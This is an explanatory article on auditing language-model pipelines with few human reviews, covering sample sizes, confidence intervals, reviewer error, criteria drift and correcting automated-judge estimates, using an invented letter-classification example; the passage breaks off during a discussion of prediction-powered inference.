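# Auditing language-model pipelines with few human labels: how many reviews are enough and where to spend them

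## What a sparse audit is and what it can be asked to do

In a sparse audit, human experts judge a small share of a system's outputs, and the organisation uses their judgements to draw conclusions about all the outputs. The systems are programs that use a language model, software that takes text as input and generates text in reply, for one or more of their steps. Public bodies use such programs to sort letters from citizens. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval and another that helps sales staff with customer care. These programs produce text much faster than the experts can read it, so the organisation has to decide how many outputs to check, which ones, and what to do with the findings.

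### A language model as one step of a program

To the rest of the program, a language-model step works like any other function that takes an input and returns an output in a prescribed form. The program inserts the input, such as a letter, into a prompt (the written instructions for the task), sends the whole text to the model, and gets back a summary, or one category from a fixed list. The next step works on that output. A component is a step of this kind, with its own prompt, input and output. A pipeline is a program that contains one or more components.

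In May 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) documented a real pipeline of this kind, its *Consult* program, which finds themes in public responses to government consultations. One component adds background to the consultation question, and the next classifies each response as for or against the proposal. Later components draw up topics from batches of responses, merge duplicates and tidy the wording, and the last assigns topics to every response. *Consult* forms the batches by the for-or-against labels, so a classification mistake carries over into the list of topics.

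Consult also checks automatically that every output has the right structure. This check is useful, but an output can pass it and still be wrong. If the model files a letter about bus fares under road safety, the program continues because the category exists and the format is valid. To catch the error, someone who knows the categories has to read the letter.

### Why expert reviews are scarce

One expert's judgement of one output is a review, and its result is a label: in the simplest case, right or wrong. Organisations depend heavily on such judgements. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use in 2025, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, with automated checks as a supplement. (They recruited largely through events and professional networks, so the figure describes their respondents better than it describes the industry.)

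How long a review takes depends on what the expert has to do. The slides for *CommentNEPA* (2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, give about five minutes of expert time per comment in letters about US environmental projects. At that pace, 10,000 outputs take 833 hours and 400 take 33. Checking a finished answer is quicker than producing one. In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from the Incubator for AI, the team that builds Consult, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses with the tool's themes already ticked, and the median review took 19 seconds. Most of those responses, though, were only a few dozen words long.

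Reviewers may not have time to check every output, even briefly. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked selectively. The UK Department for Transport (DfT) faced the same limit with a similar tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses. DfT staff read a random sample of responses when they review the tool's list of themes, and DfT's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) names the size of that sample as a key challenge.

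Showing the expert the machine's answer first saves time but may bias the expert towards it. DfT measured agreement between its tool and human analysts with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrongly assigned ones. The score was 0.75 when the analysts worked without seeing the tool's output and 0.93 when they corrected that output. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so this bias may not explain the whole gap, but a team that wants an accurate failure rate has some reason to hide the machine's answer from at least some reviewers.

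Experts also disagree with each other. Pairs of reviewers or expert groups agreed 55% of the time in the water review, 62% in DSIT's own earlier test and 65% in the Incubator's evaluation, though the three figures measure agreement in somewhat different ways. The central quantity of any audit is the failure rate, the share of a component's outputs that an expert would call wrong. If two experts would call different outputs wrong, the failure rate depends on whom the organisation asks. Before counting errors, the organisation therefore has to name who decides and write down what counts as an error.

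### Auditing during use

An online audit takes place while the pipeline is in use, whereas a test before release uses a fixed set of letters with known answers. Experts review outputs from the live stream, and the team uses their labels to decide whether to correct a letter, hold back a batch or rewrite a prompt. The phrase "sparse human feedback during online audit" comes from *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025), which presents software that lets experts comment on one batch of letters before the next batch runs with revised prompts.

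The pipeline changes during the audit because the team uses the reviews to revise it. If the team replaces a prompt on the 15th of the month, its labels from the first half of the month describe a component that no longer runs. The letters change too, for instance when a campaign group sends thousands of copies of the same text.

### The running example

In an invented example, a pipeline handles 10,000 letters a month in three steps. It extracts the concerns from each letter, assigns the letter to a category and writes a summary. The review budget is 400 expert reviews a month. Those reviews cover 1.3% of the 30,000 outputs if they are spread over all three steps, or 4% of the category assignments if they all go to that step. For simplicity, every output has one label that any expert would give.

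In the category step, 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, a failure rate of 10%. The team also runs a judge, a language model that scores every output cheaply and may be biased. In this example, the judge either flags an output as suspect or passes it. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses example prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human review. At five minutes a review, $0.20 works out to $2.40 an hour, so the real price gap is probably much wider.

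| | Expert: wrong | Expert: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Judge passes | 300 | 8,300 | 8,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 700 + 8,300 = 9,000 outputs, or 90%, but a judge that never flagged anything would also score 90%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when most outputs are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate while barely telling right from wrong. The shares of wrong and right outputs that the judge flags are more informative. This judge flags 700 of the 1,000 wrong outputs, or 70%, and 700 of the 9,000 right ones, or 7.8%. Its flags therefore carry information, but half of them are false alarms. It flags 14% of all outputs, so using that share as the failure rate would give an estimate four percentage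 points too high.

The team never sees this table. It knows the row totals, 1,400 and 8,600, because the judge scores everything, but its only information about how each row divides into right and wrong comes from the 400 reviews.

### Estimating from a random sample

Suppose the team randomly samples 400 of the 10,000 letters, so that each letter has the same 4% chance of reaching an expert. On average, the sample contains 40 wrong outputs, or 10%, which matches the true failure rate, but any particular sample may contain 33 or 46.

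The standard error measures how far luck of this kind typically moves the estimate. For a share *p* estimated from *n* random reviews it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. (Because the 400 come from a finite pile of 10,000, the exact figure is slightly smaller, 1.47.)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the experts find 40 errors, the interval is 10% ± 2.9 points, from 7.1% to 12.9%. If the team repeated the whole draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The team can say that roughly 700 to 1,300 letters went to the wrong category this month. Whether that is precise enough depends on how the team will use the estimate.

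These results require the letters to be drawn at random. If a supervisor instead picks 400 that seem typical, the same formula still produces an interval, but such intervals may not contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Four jobs for the same reviews

The calculations above are for estimating a failure rate, as when a manager wants to know how often the category step fails. A good estimate has a small standard error and no bias. The experts can review the sample at the end of the month, as long as it covers the whole month.

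When an audit is meant to raise an alarm, timing matters most. Pan and colleagues report that newer models can break a working system, and that one team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Suppose an update at the end of the first week raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%. A team that saves its reviews for the last day of the month finds out three weeks late, after the system has failed on about 1,500 of the roughly 7,500 letters processed since the update. A team that reviews 100 random letters each week can expect to find about 20 errors in the second week, up from the usual 10. With 100 reviews and a 10% failure rate, the standard error is 3 points, so the jump is more than three times the typical chance variation.

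An audit can also be used to catch individual bad outputs, such as a citizen's complaint sent to the wrong desk. A precise estimate of how often this happens does not help that citizen, so this kind of audit is judged by how many errors experts find and correct in time.

The last job is choosing or improving a prompt. To compare two prompts, the team needs reviews of outputs from both. If one prompt fails 10% of the time and the other 8%, the estimated difference from 200 reviews of each has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. To improve a prompt, the team benefits most from many examples of failures, each with an expert's explanation of what went wrong, but a random sample contains few failures.

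The same 400 reviews can serve one of these jobs well and another badly. Here is what the experts would find, on average, under three ways of drawing them:

| 400 random reviews from | Errors found | Failure rate among reviewed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 outputs | 40 | 10% |
| The 1,400 flagged outputs | 200 | 50% |
| The 8,600 passed outputs | 14 | 3.5% |

Flagged outputs are the obvious place to look for errors, because experts find five times as many there as in a sample of the same size drawn from all outputs. But the error rate among flagged outputs is useless as an estimate of the overall failure rate. It is 50% when the true rate is 10%, and the usual formula would give a respectable-looking interval of about 45% to 55%. More reviews do not help, as Ao and colleagues prove for plain averages of selectively reviewed outputs. Experts who reviewed all 1,400 flagged outputs would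 still find 50% of them wrong. Dividing the 700 errors found by all 10,000 letters gives 7%, which is too low because the experts never see the 300 errors that the judge passed.

Reviewing only flagged outputs can also miss a rise in the failure rate. If 1,000 more letters start going to the wrong category in a way the judge does not detect, the failure rate doubles to 20%. The judge still flags 1,400 outputs and half of them are still wrong, so the experts' reviews show no change from last month.

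The random sample of all outputs avoids both problems, but it contains only 40 of the 1,000 errors. A team that cares about both jobs can split the budget. If the experts review 200 outputs drawn at random from the full set and 200 more from the flagged ones not yet reviewed, they find about 120 errors. The first 200 alone still give a fair estimate of the failure rate, though the interval widens from ± 2.9 points to ± 4.2.

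## How many reviews a question needs

With 400 random reviews, the team can estimate the failure rate of its category step to within 2.9 points. A team can also run this calculation in reverse, starting with the error it can tolerate to find how many reviews it needs. Before the first review, it has to write down the exact question, the tolerable error, and the chance it accepts of a larger error.

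A usable question names the component, the period and the quantity, for instance "What share of this month's category assignments would our experts call wrong?" Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, show how the other two choices enter. They measure how closely a language model agrees with people about which documents are relevant to a search query, and they fix a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of 0.05 in advance. Their procedure adds one human judgement at a time and stops once the margin is below that limit. In earlier work with simple random samples, a few hundred human judgements were enough. (Checking an interval after every label can make it less reliable than its 95% suggests. Confidence sequences, which stay valid however often one looks, solve that problem.)

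Agreement scores need their own formulas. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the number of labels needed for one such score. The calculation is simpler for a failure rate.

### From a margin to a number

The margin of error *e* of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors:

*e* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and solving for the number of reviews gives

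*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*².

For a failure rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.09/0.0009 = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 reviews. The monthly budget of 400 is just enough. Because the formula divides by *e*², halving the margin requires four times as many reviews.

The formula uses *p*, the rate the team wants to estimate, so the team has to start with a guess. Last month's rate or the rate from a small pilot is usually good enough. A team with no idea can use 50%, which gives the largest possible *n*.

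| Margin | Reviews if the rate is near 10% | Reviews if the rate could be anything | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 139 | 385 | 738 |
| ± 3 points | 385 | 1,068 | 2,050 |
| ± 2 points | 865 | 2,401 | 4,612 |
| ± 1 point | 3,458 | 9,604 | 18,445 |

A higher confidence level also requires more reviews. Estimating to within ± 3 points takes 385 reviews at 95% confidence, but 664 at 99%, because the factor 1.96 becomes 2.58. At 90%, it takes 271.

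The number of letters hardly affects the margin of error. A random sample of 400 reviews gives about ± 2.9 points whether the pipeline handled 10,000 letters or a million. A smaller total reduces the number of reviews needed only when the sample is a large part of it. The team can then divide the planned number of reviews, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of letters. For 10,000 letters, this reduces 385 reviews to 370, and 3,458 to 2,570.

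Teams often need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the department will switch off the category step if more than 15% of its assignments are wrong, and the true rate is 10%. With 139 reviews, the margin of error is about 5 points, and the team has only an even chance of showing that the step meets the limit, because about half of all samples give an estimate above 10% and their intervals then extend past 15%. With 400 reviews, the interval stays below 15% as long as the experts find no more than 47 errors, which happens in about nine samples out of ten. If the true rate were 13%, 1,087 reviews would still give only an even chance.

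### A guarantee that holds for any rate

The last column of the table comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of quantities with a fixed range. For *n* random reviews, the chance that the estimate misses the true rate by *e* or more is at most

2 × exp(−2*ne*²).

Setting this to 5% and solving gives *n* = ln(40)/(2*e*²), or about 1.84/*e*². The result holds for any failure rate and sample size, and it doesn't rely on a normal approximation. Choi and colleagues note that it also covers samples drawn without replacement, as they are here.

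At a 10% failure rate, Hoeffding's inequality requires 5.3 times as many reviews as the usual formula. For a margin of ±1 point, it requires more reviews than there are letters. With 400 reviews, it guarantees a margin of only ±6.8 points. It bounds the chance of an error of 5 points or more at 27%, but at a 10% failure rate the actual chance is roughly one in a thousand. When Choi and colleagues drew 5,000 repeated samples from test sets with known answers, large errors were always rarer than the inequality allows.

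For a simple right-or-wrong audit, I would use the Clopper-Pearson interval, described below, instead of Hoeffding's inequality. It also guarantees 95% coverage for any rate and sample size, and it is much narrower. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when experts give scores on a scale, because the Clopper-Pearson interval applies only to right-or-wrong labels.

### Letters reviewed in batches

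These numbers apply only if the team draws each letter separately. It may be easier to pull 40 batches of 10 consecutive letters, but letters that arrive together may be copies of one campaign text, and a model that misfiles one copy will probably misfile the rest. Reviewing all ten letters in such a batch gives little more information than reviewing one.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of outputs per batch. The intraclass correlation *ρ* is 0 if outputs in the same batch are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With batches of 10 and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 400 reviews give as much precision as about 400/2.8 = 143 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2.9 to 4.9 points.

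Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on two test sets for language models. One contains school mathematics problems made by varying the details of a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide as before, so it contained the true score in only 51% of draws. The other set contains programming tasks from 12 software projects, and its *ρ* was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for the mathematics problems. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random.

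Because *ρ* varies this much, a team should estimate it from its own earlier labels or, better still, draw letters one by one. With individual draws, even a campaign of 3,000 identical letters does no harm to an estimate about this month's letters. The same isn't true of a forecast for next month, because next month's campaigns will be different.

### Small samples and rare errors

The ± 1.96 rule assumes that estimates follow a bell curve around the true rate, which works badly when the experts find few errors. If they check 20 summaries and find one mistake, the rule gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. If they find none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though 20 good summaries can't prove that all 10,000 are good. A team that stops reviewing as soon as the margin is small enough could therefore stop after a few correct outputs.

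Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the rule by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, named after the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, generated samples of 3 to 100 results, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates, and the rule does worse near 0% and 100%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, 13% of samples of 100 contain no errors (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13), so the interval misses the true rate at least that often.

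Better intervals are easy to calculate. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated at that true rate and not at the observed one. For an observed share *p̂* and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the error rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding the observed number of errors or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding that number or more. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, usually more, so it is wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval can start from the assumption that all error rates are equally likely. Updating this assumption with the labels gives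 a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + errors and 1 + correct outputs, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Errors found | ± 1.96 rule | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 4 of 400 | 0.0% to 2.0% | 0.4% to 2.5% | 0.3% to 2.5% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
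| 40 of 400 | 7.1% to 12.9% | 7.4% to 13.3% | 7.2% to 13.4% | 7.4% to 13.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. They accept that the simple rule works for large samples but decline to say how large, probably because the answer depends on the number of errors. In the table, 400 reviews are plenty for the simple rule when 40 outputs are wrong, but when only four are wrong, its upper end is half a percentage point too low. The better intervals take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the simple rule except for planning.

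### When the experts find no errors

Suppose the experts review 400 random summaries and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. After 400 clean reviews the failure rate may still be as high as 3/400 = 0.75%, or about 75 bad summaries a month. (The Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.92%, because a two-sided interval reserves only 2.5% for this end.)

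By the same rule, the team needs 3,000 reviews without an error to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%, which would use its whole review budget for seven and a half months. A single error in 400 reviews raises the upper limit from 0.75% to 1.2%. Random sampling is therefore a poor tool for very rare, serious failures, and the team does better to search where it expects them.

### What the labels establish without random selection

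None of the formulas above apply if the 400 letters were picked by a supervisor or because citizens complained. Suppose the experts find 40 of these letters in the wrong category and 360 in the right one. Nobody has read the other 9,600 of the 10,000 letters. If all of those are right, the failure rate is 40/10,000 = 0.4%, and if all are wrong, it is 9,640/10,000 = 96.4%. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds. The bounds have no confidence level because they don't depend on chance, and every rate between them fits the labels.

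The gap between the bounds equals the share of letters that nobody has reviewed. With 2,000 hand-picked reviews, the gap is still 80 percentage points. The experts would have to read about 9,400 letters to get a range as narrow as the one from 400 random reviews.

Assumptions can narrow the range, and it helps to state them. If the team assumes that unreviewed letters fail between half and twice as often as reviewed ones, the bounds become 5.2% and 19.6%. How plausible that assumption is depends on how the supervisor chose which letters to review.

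The same arithmetic applies to gaps in a random sample. Suppose the experts skip 40 of 400 randomly drawn letters because they are long or hard to read, and find 36 errors in the other 360. The error rate among the reviewed letters is 10%, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 36/400 = 9%, if the model got all the skipped letters right, to 76/400 = 19%, if it got them all wrong. This range does not yet allow for chance. Long letters may well be harder for the model too. It is worth getting those 40 reviewed before drawing any new ones.

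### Mistakes by reviewers

So far, every output has had one label that any expert would give. Now suppose the experts make mistakes: they pass 5% of the wrong outputs and call 5% of the right ones wrong. With a true failure rate of 10%, the share they call wrong is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14.

If reviewers misjudge 5% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, a true error rate of 10% is measured as 14%. The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones. The distortion is worst for components that rarely make errors, where a true rate of 1% is measured as 5.9%. The measured rate can also be too low. If experts who see the machine's answer first miss 30% of the errors and wrongly reject only 1% of the right outputs, a true rate of 10% is measured as 7.9%.

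More reviews do not correct for the experts' mistakes. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and experts mislabel 5% of the correct outputs and 5% of the wrong ones. In 400 reviews they call about 56 outputs wrong, or 14%, and the interval runs from 10.6% to 17.4%, which already excludes the true rate. With 4,000 reviews, the interval narrows around the same 14%, to between 12.9% and 15.1%.

If the team knows how often its experts err, it can work back from the observed rate to the true one: (0.14 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.10. Choi and colleagues use the same correction for a judge. The correction widens the margin of error from 3.4 to 3.8 points, and it depends on good estimates of the experts' error rates. If the team assumes that experts wrongly reject 3% of good outputs when they really reject 5%, it gets 12% instead of 10%.

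It may be easier to have a second expert check every output that the first one calls wrong. About 18 of the 56 rejected outputs are in fact right, so this is where most of the damage is. If the second expert errs just as often but independently, and the team counts only the outputs that both call wrong, the rate reads as

0.10 × 0.95² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.0925.

That is within a point of the truth. The budget of 400 then covers about 351 first reviews and 49 second ones, and the margin is ± 3.0 points. This method assumes that the two experts make mistakes independently, but a letter that is half about bus fares and half about road safety may mislead both in the same way.

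### Second opinions or more outputs

Reviewing every output twice halves the number of different outputs a team can review, which widens the margin to 4.2 points. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that when a team has a fixed number of imperfect labels to find the better of two classifiers (programs that assign categories), it does best to collect one label each for as many outputs as it can. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that, in simulated repeats of human evaluations, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

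Both results are about rankings, and a ranking can stay correct despite reviewer mistakes that make an estimate badly wrong. If reviewers mark 5% of failures as passes and 5% of passes as failures, true failure rates of 10% and 8% appear as 14% and 12.2%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, but the better version still ranks first. A manager who wants to know what share of letters went astray, however, gets 14% instead of 10%, and can't tell that it is too high with only one label per letter.

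A limited amount of double review is worth doing to estimate how often experts make mistakes. If mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, two experts who each err 5% of the time disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of outputs. The team can have 300 outputs reviewed once, have a second expert review 100 of them, and count the disagreements. Nine or ten disagreements would fit a 5% error rate, while 30 would mean that the failure rate needs a large correction or that the experts understand the task differently. This count misses mistakes that both experts make.

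The advice also changes when experts give graded scores and the team wants to measure how much their opinions vary. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on the metric. For the mean absolute error, the average distance between two sets of scores, extra ratings per item helped more than extra items, and even with 1,000 items it took at least 25 raters to separate two models reliably. When the metric counted wins, more items were better. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found cases in which a budget of 1,000 ratings was enough only with 40 to 100 ratings per item, which leaves 10 to 25 items. Such designs suit questions like how offensive people find a text, but would be wasteful for deciding whether a letter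 about bus fares belongs under transport.

Experts sometimes disagree without either being mistaken. If one calls 8% of assignments wrong and another 12% because they draw the line between two categories differently, the average of 10% describes neither of them. Unless the organisation has named one person to decide, it can define the failure rate as the average over its experts. The number of experts then matters as well as the number of reviews, because two people are a small sample of opinions however many letters they read. The team should also assign letters to reviewers at random. If the lenient expert takes the first half of the month and the strict one the second, the measured failure rate rises from 8% to 12% even though the pipeline's performance hasn't changed.

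### Criteria that shift during the work

Even a single expert may apply a different standard by the end of the month. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed such a shift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, when they asked nine practitioners to grade the outputs of a pipeline that extracts names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners used software that turned their grades and written criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked those criteria out as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

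Some participants added a criterion when they met a kind of bad output they had not thought of. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how common this was, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades. One gave bad grades to outputs that no longer seemed bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Participants also disagreed with each other. For the hashtag #Nike, one wanted no entity, and another wanted "Nike" without the symbol.

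The study had nine participants, each working in a single session on a task that was not their own, so it can show that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, and new outputs keep coming. I find that plausible for open-ended work such as summaries, but less so for a fixed list of categories, where reviewers may come across most of the questions in a few dozen borderline letters.

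Later work mostly takes the phenomenon as given. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool for steering automated scoring and assumes that people derive their criteria from examples. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team building an educational chatbot. The developers had experts revise the draft criteria, then showed them outputs next to a judge's ratings, and the experts disagreed with some of those ratings. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for judges, includes an item on whether the criteria changed after tuning.

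A failure rate can mislead if it averages labels from before and after a change in the grading rules. Suppose that after 200 reviews the experts decide that a letter with two topics must go to the category of its main request. Under the old rule 10% of assignments were wrong, and under the new one 14% are. Pooling equal numbers of labels from each gives 12%, which is not the failure rate under either rule. The team can avoid most of this problem by using the first 30 or so reviews to settle the rules and leaving those reviews out of the estimate. If the rules change later, the team has to regrade some outputs, but seldom all of them. If the change only makes the rules stricter, the experts need to recheck only the 180 outputs they passed, because those already marked wrong stay wrong. If it only relaxes the rules, they need to recheck only the 20 they marked wrong.

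Reviewers may also change their standards without meaning to. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same human-written idea, and the participants did not know it would return. Agreement between a person's two ratings of it was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical. Zhang, Wang and Chen had meanwhile tuned a system to the first-round ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

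The title claims somewhat more than the data support. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that they drift together. Research ideas are also harder to judge than the category of a letter. But the team can easily use the same method by slipping 20 letters from earlier months back into the pile each month, unmarked, using 5% of its budget. If experts make mistakes on 5% of letters, as assumed above, about two of the 20 labels should change by chance. If six or seven change, nearly all from right to wrong, the experts have probably become stricter, and a rise in the failure rate that month may have nothing to do with the pipeline.

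## Using an automated judge to stretch the reviews

In the running example, the judge's flag rate of 14% overstates the true failure rate of 10%, but the team can use its 400 expert reviews to measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. A correction is worthwhile only if it estimates the failure rate more precisely than just counting the failures in those 400 reviews, and some corrections are less precise than that count.

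Suppose the team draws its 400 letters at random and, by slightly bad luck, gets 64 flagged outputs instead of the typical 56.

| | Expert: wrong | Expert: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 324 | 336 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

Counting errors gives 44/400 = 11%, one point too high. The team also knows that the judge flagged 14% of all letters but 16% of the sampled ones, so it can tell that the sample contains too many suspect outputs. The corrections below differ in how they use that knowledge. (They all assume random reviews. Sending more of the flagged outputs to experts on purpose requires different weights.)

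### Working back from the flag rate

The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, 70% in the example. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that it flags, 7.8%. If *p* is the failure rate, the judge's flag rate *q* is

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.078 × 0.90 = 0.14.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.14 − 0.078)/(0.70 − 0.078) = 0.10.

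Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and the same arithmetic removes the effect of reviewers' mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the raw rate can err in either direction. The example judge's flag rate is too high when the true failure rate is below 20.6% and too low when it is above. At a true failure rate of 5% the judge flags 10.9% of outputs, and at 40% it flags 32.7%.

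In practice, the team has to estimate *s* and *f* from the reviewed outputs. In the sample above, the judge flags 32 of 44 wrong outputs (72.7%) and 32 of 356 right ones (9.0%), so the corrected failure rate is (0.14 − 0.090)/(0.727 − 0.090) = 7.9%. That is further from the truth than the simple count of experts' verdicts, 44 wrong out of 400 (11%). The formula ignores that count, which is the most direct evidence in the sample. It also divides by 0.64, which magnifies any chance error in the numerator.

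With *n*₁ wrong and *n*₀ right outputs among the reviewed ones, the variance of the corrected estimate (the square of its standard error) is approximately

[*p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *f*)².

The flag rate adds no sampling error here because the judge scores every letter. A random sample of *n* reviews contains about 0.1*n* wrong outputs and 0.9*n* right ones, so the sensitivity route's estimate has a variance of 0.221/*n*. The simple count has a variance of 0.10 × 0.90/*n* = 0.090/*n*. The sensitivity route needs about 2.5 times as many reviews for the same precision, and with 400 reviews its margin of error is ± 4.6 points instead of ± 2.9. If the team could choose how many wrong and right outputs to review, the best mix would contain 16% wrong ones and reduce the factor to 2.4. But experts have to read about ten letters to find one wrong output,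 so collecting that mix would take more reviews than it saves.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both of the judge's rates. In 10,000 simulated audits at each of 21 accuracy levels, it contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval calculated from the judge's raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. But Lee and colleagues' interval is wide. For a typical sample from the running example, where the judge flagged 28 of 40 wrong outputs and 28 of 360 right ones, it runs from 5.2% to 14.9%. The Wilson interval from the same reviews, without the judge, runs from 7.4% to 13.3%.

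Lee and colleagues also work out when their method beats human review alone. By their formula, a judge that recognises right and wrong outputs equally well must classify about 93% of each correctly when the failure rate is 10%, and about 98% when it is 2%. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. None was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

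### Correcting the average with the judge's errors

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average score over all outputs and adds the average of expert score minus judge score on the reviewed ones. In the sample of 400 reviewed outputs, the judge flags 64 and the experts call 44 wrong, so the judge overcounts by 20/400 = 5 percentage points. The judge flags 14% of all outputs, so the estimate is 14% − 5% = 9%.

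The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, because a random sample shows, on average, exactly how far the judge's score is off. Its precision depends on how much the difference between expert and judge varies from letter to letter. That difference is 0 when they agree, +1 for an error the judge misses and −1 for a false alarm. The full month contains 300 missed errors and 700 false alarms, so the variance of the estimate is

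[0.03 + 0.07 − (0.03 − 0.07)²]/*n* = 0.098/*n*.

The simple count has a variance of 0.090/*n*, so using a judge with 90% agreement in this way gives a slightly worse estimate than using no judge.

The plain correction adjusts too much when the sample is unusual. This sample has 8 too many flagged letters, and the plain correction counts them as 8 extra errors. But over the whole month, experts would call only 50% of flagged letters and 3.5% of passed letters wrong. Replacing 8 passed letters with 8 flagged ones therefore adds only 8 × (0.50 − 0.035) = 3.7 errors on average.

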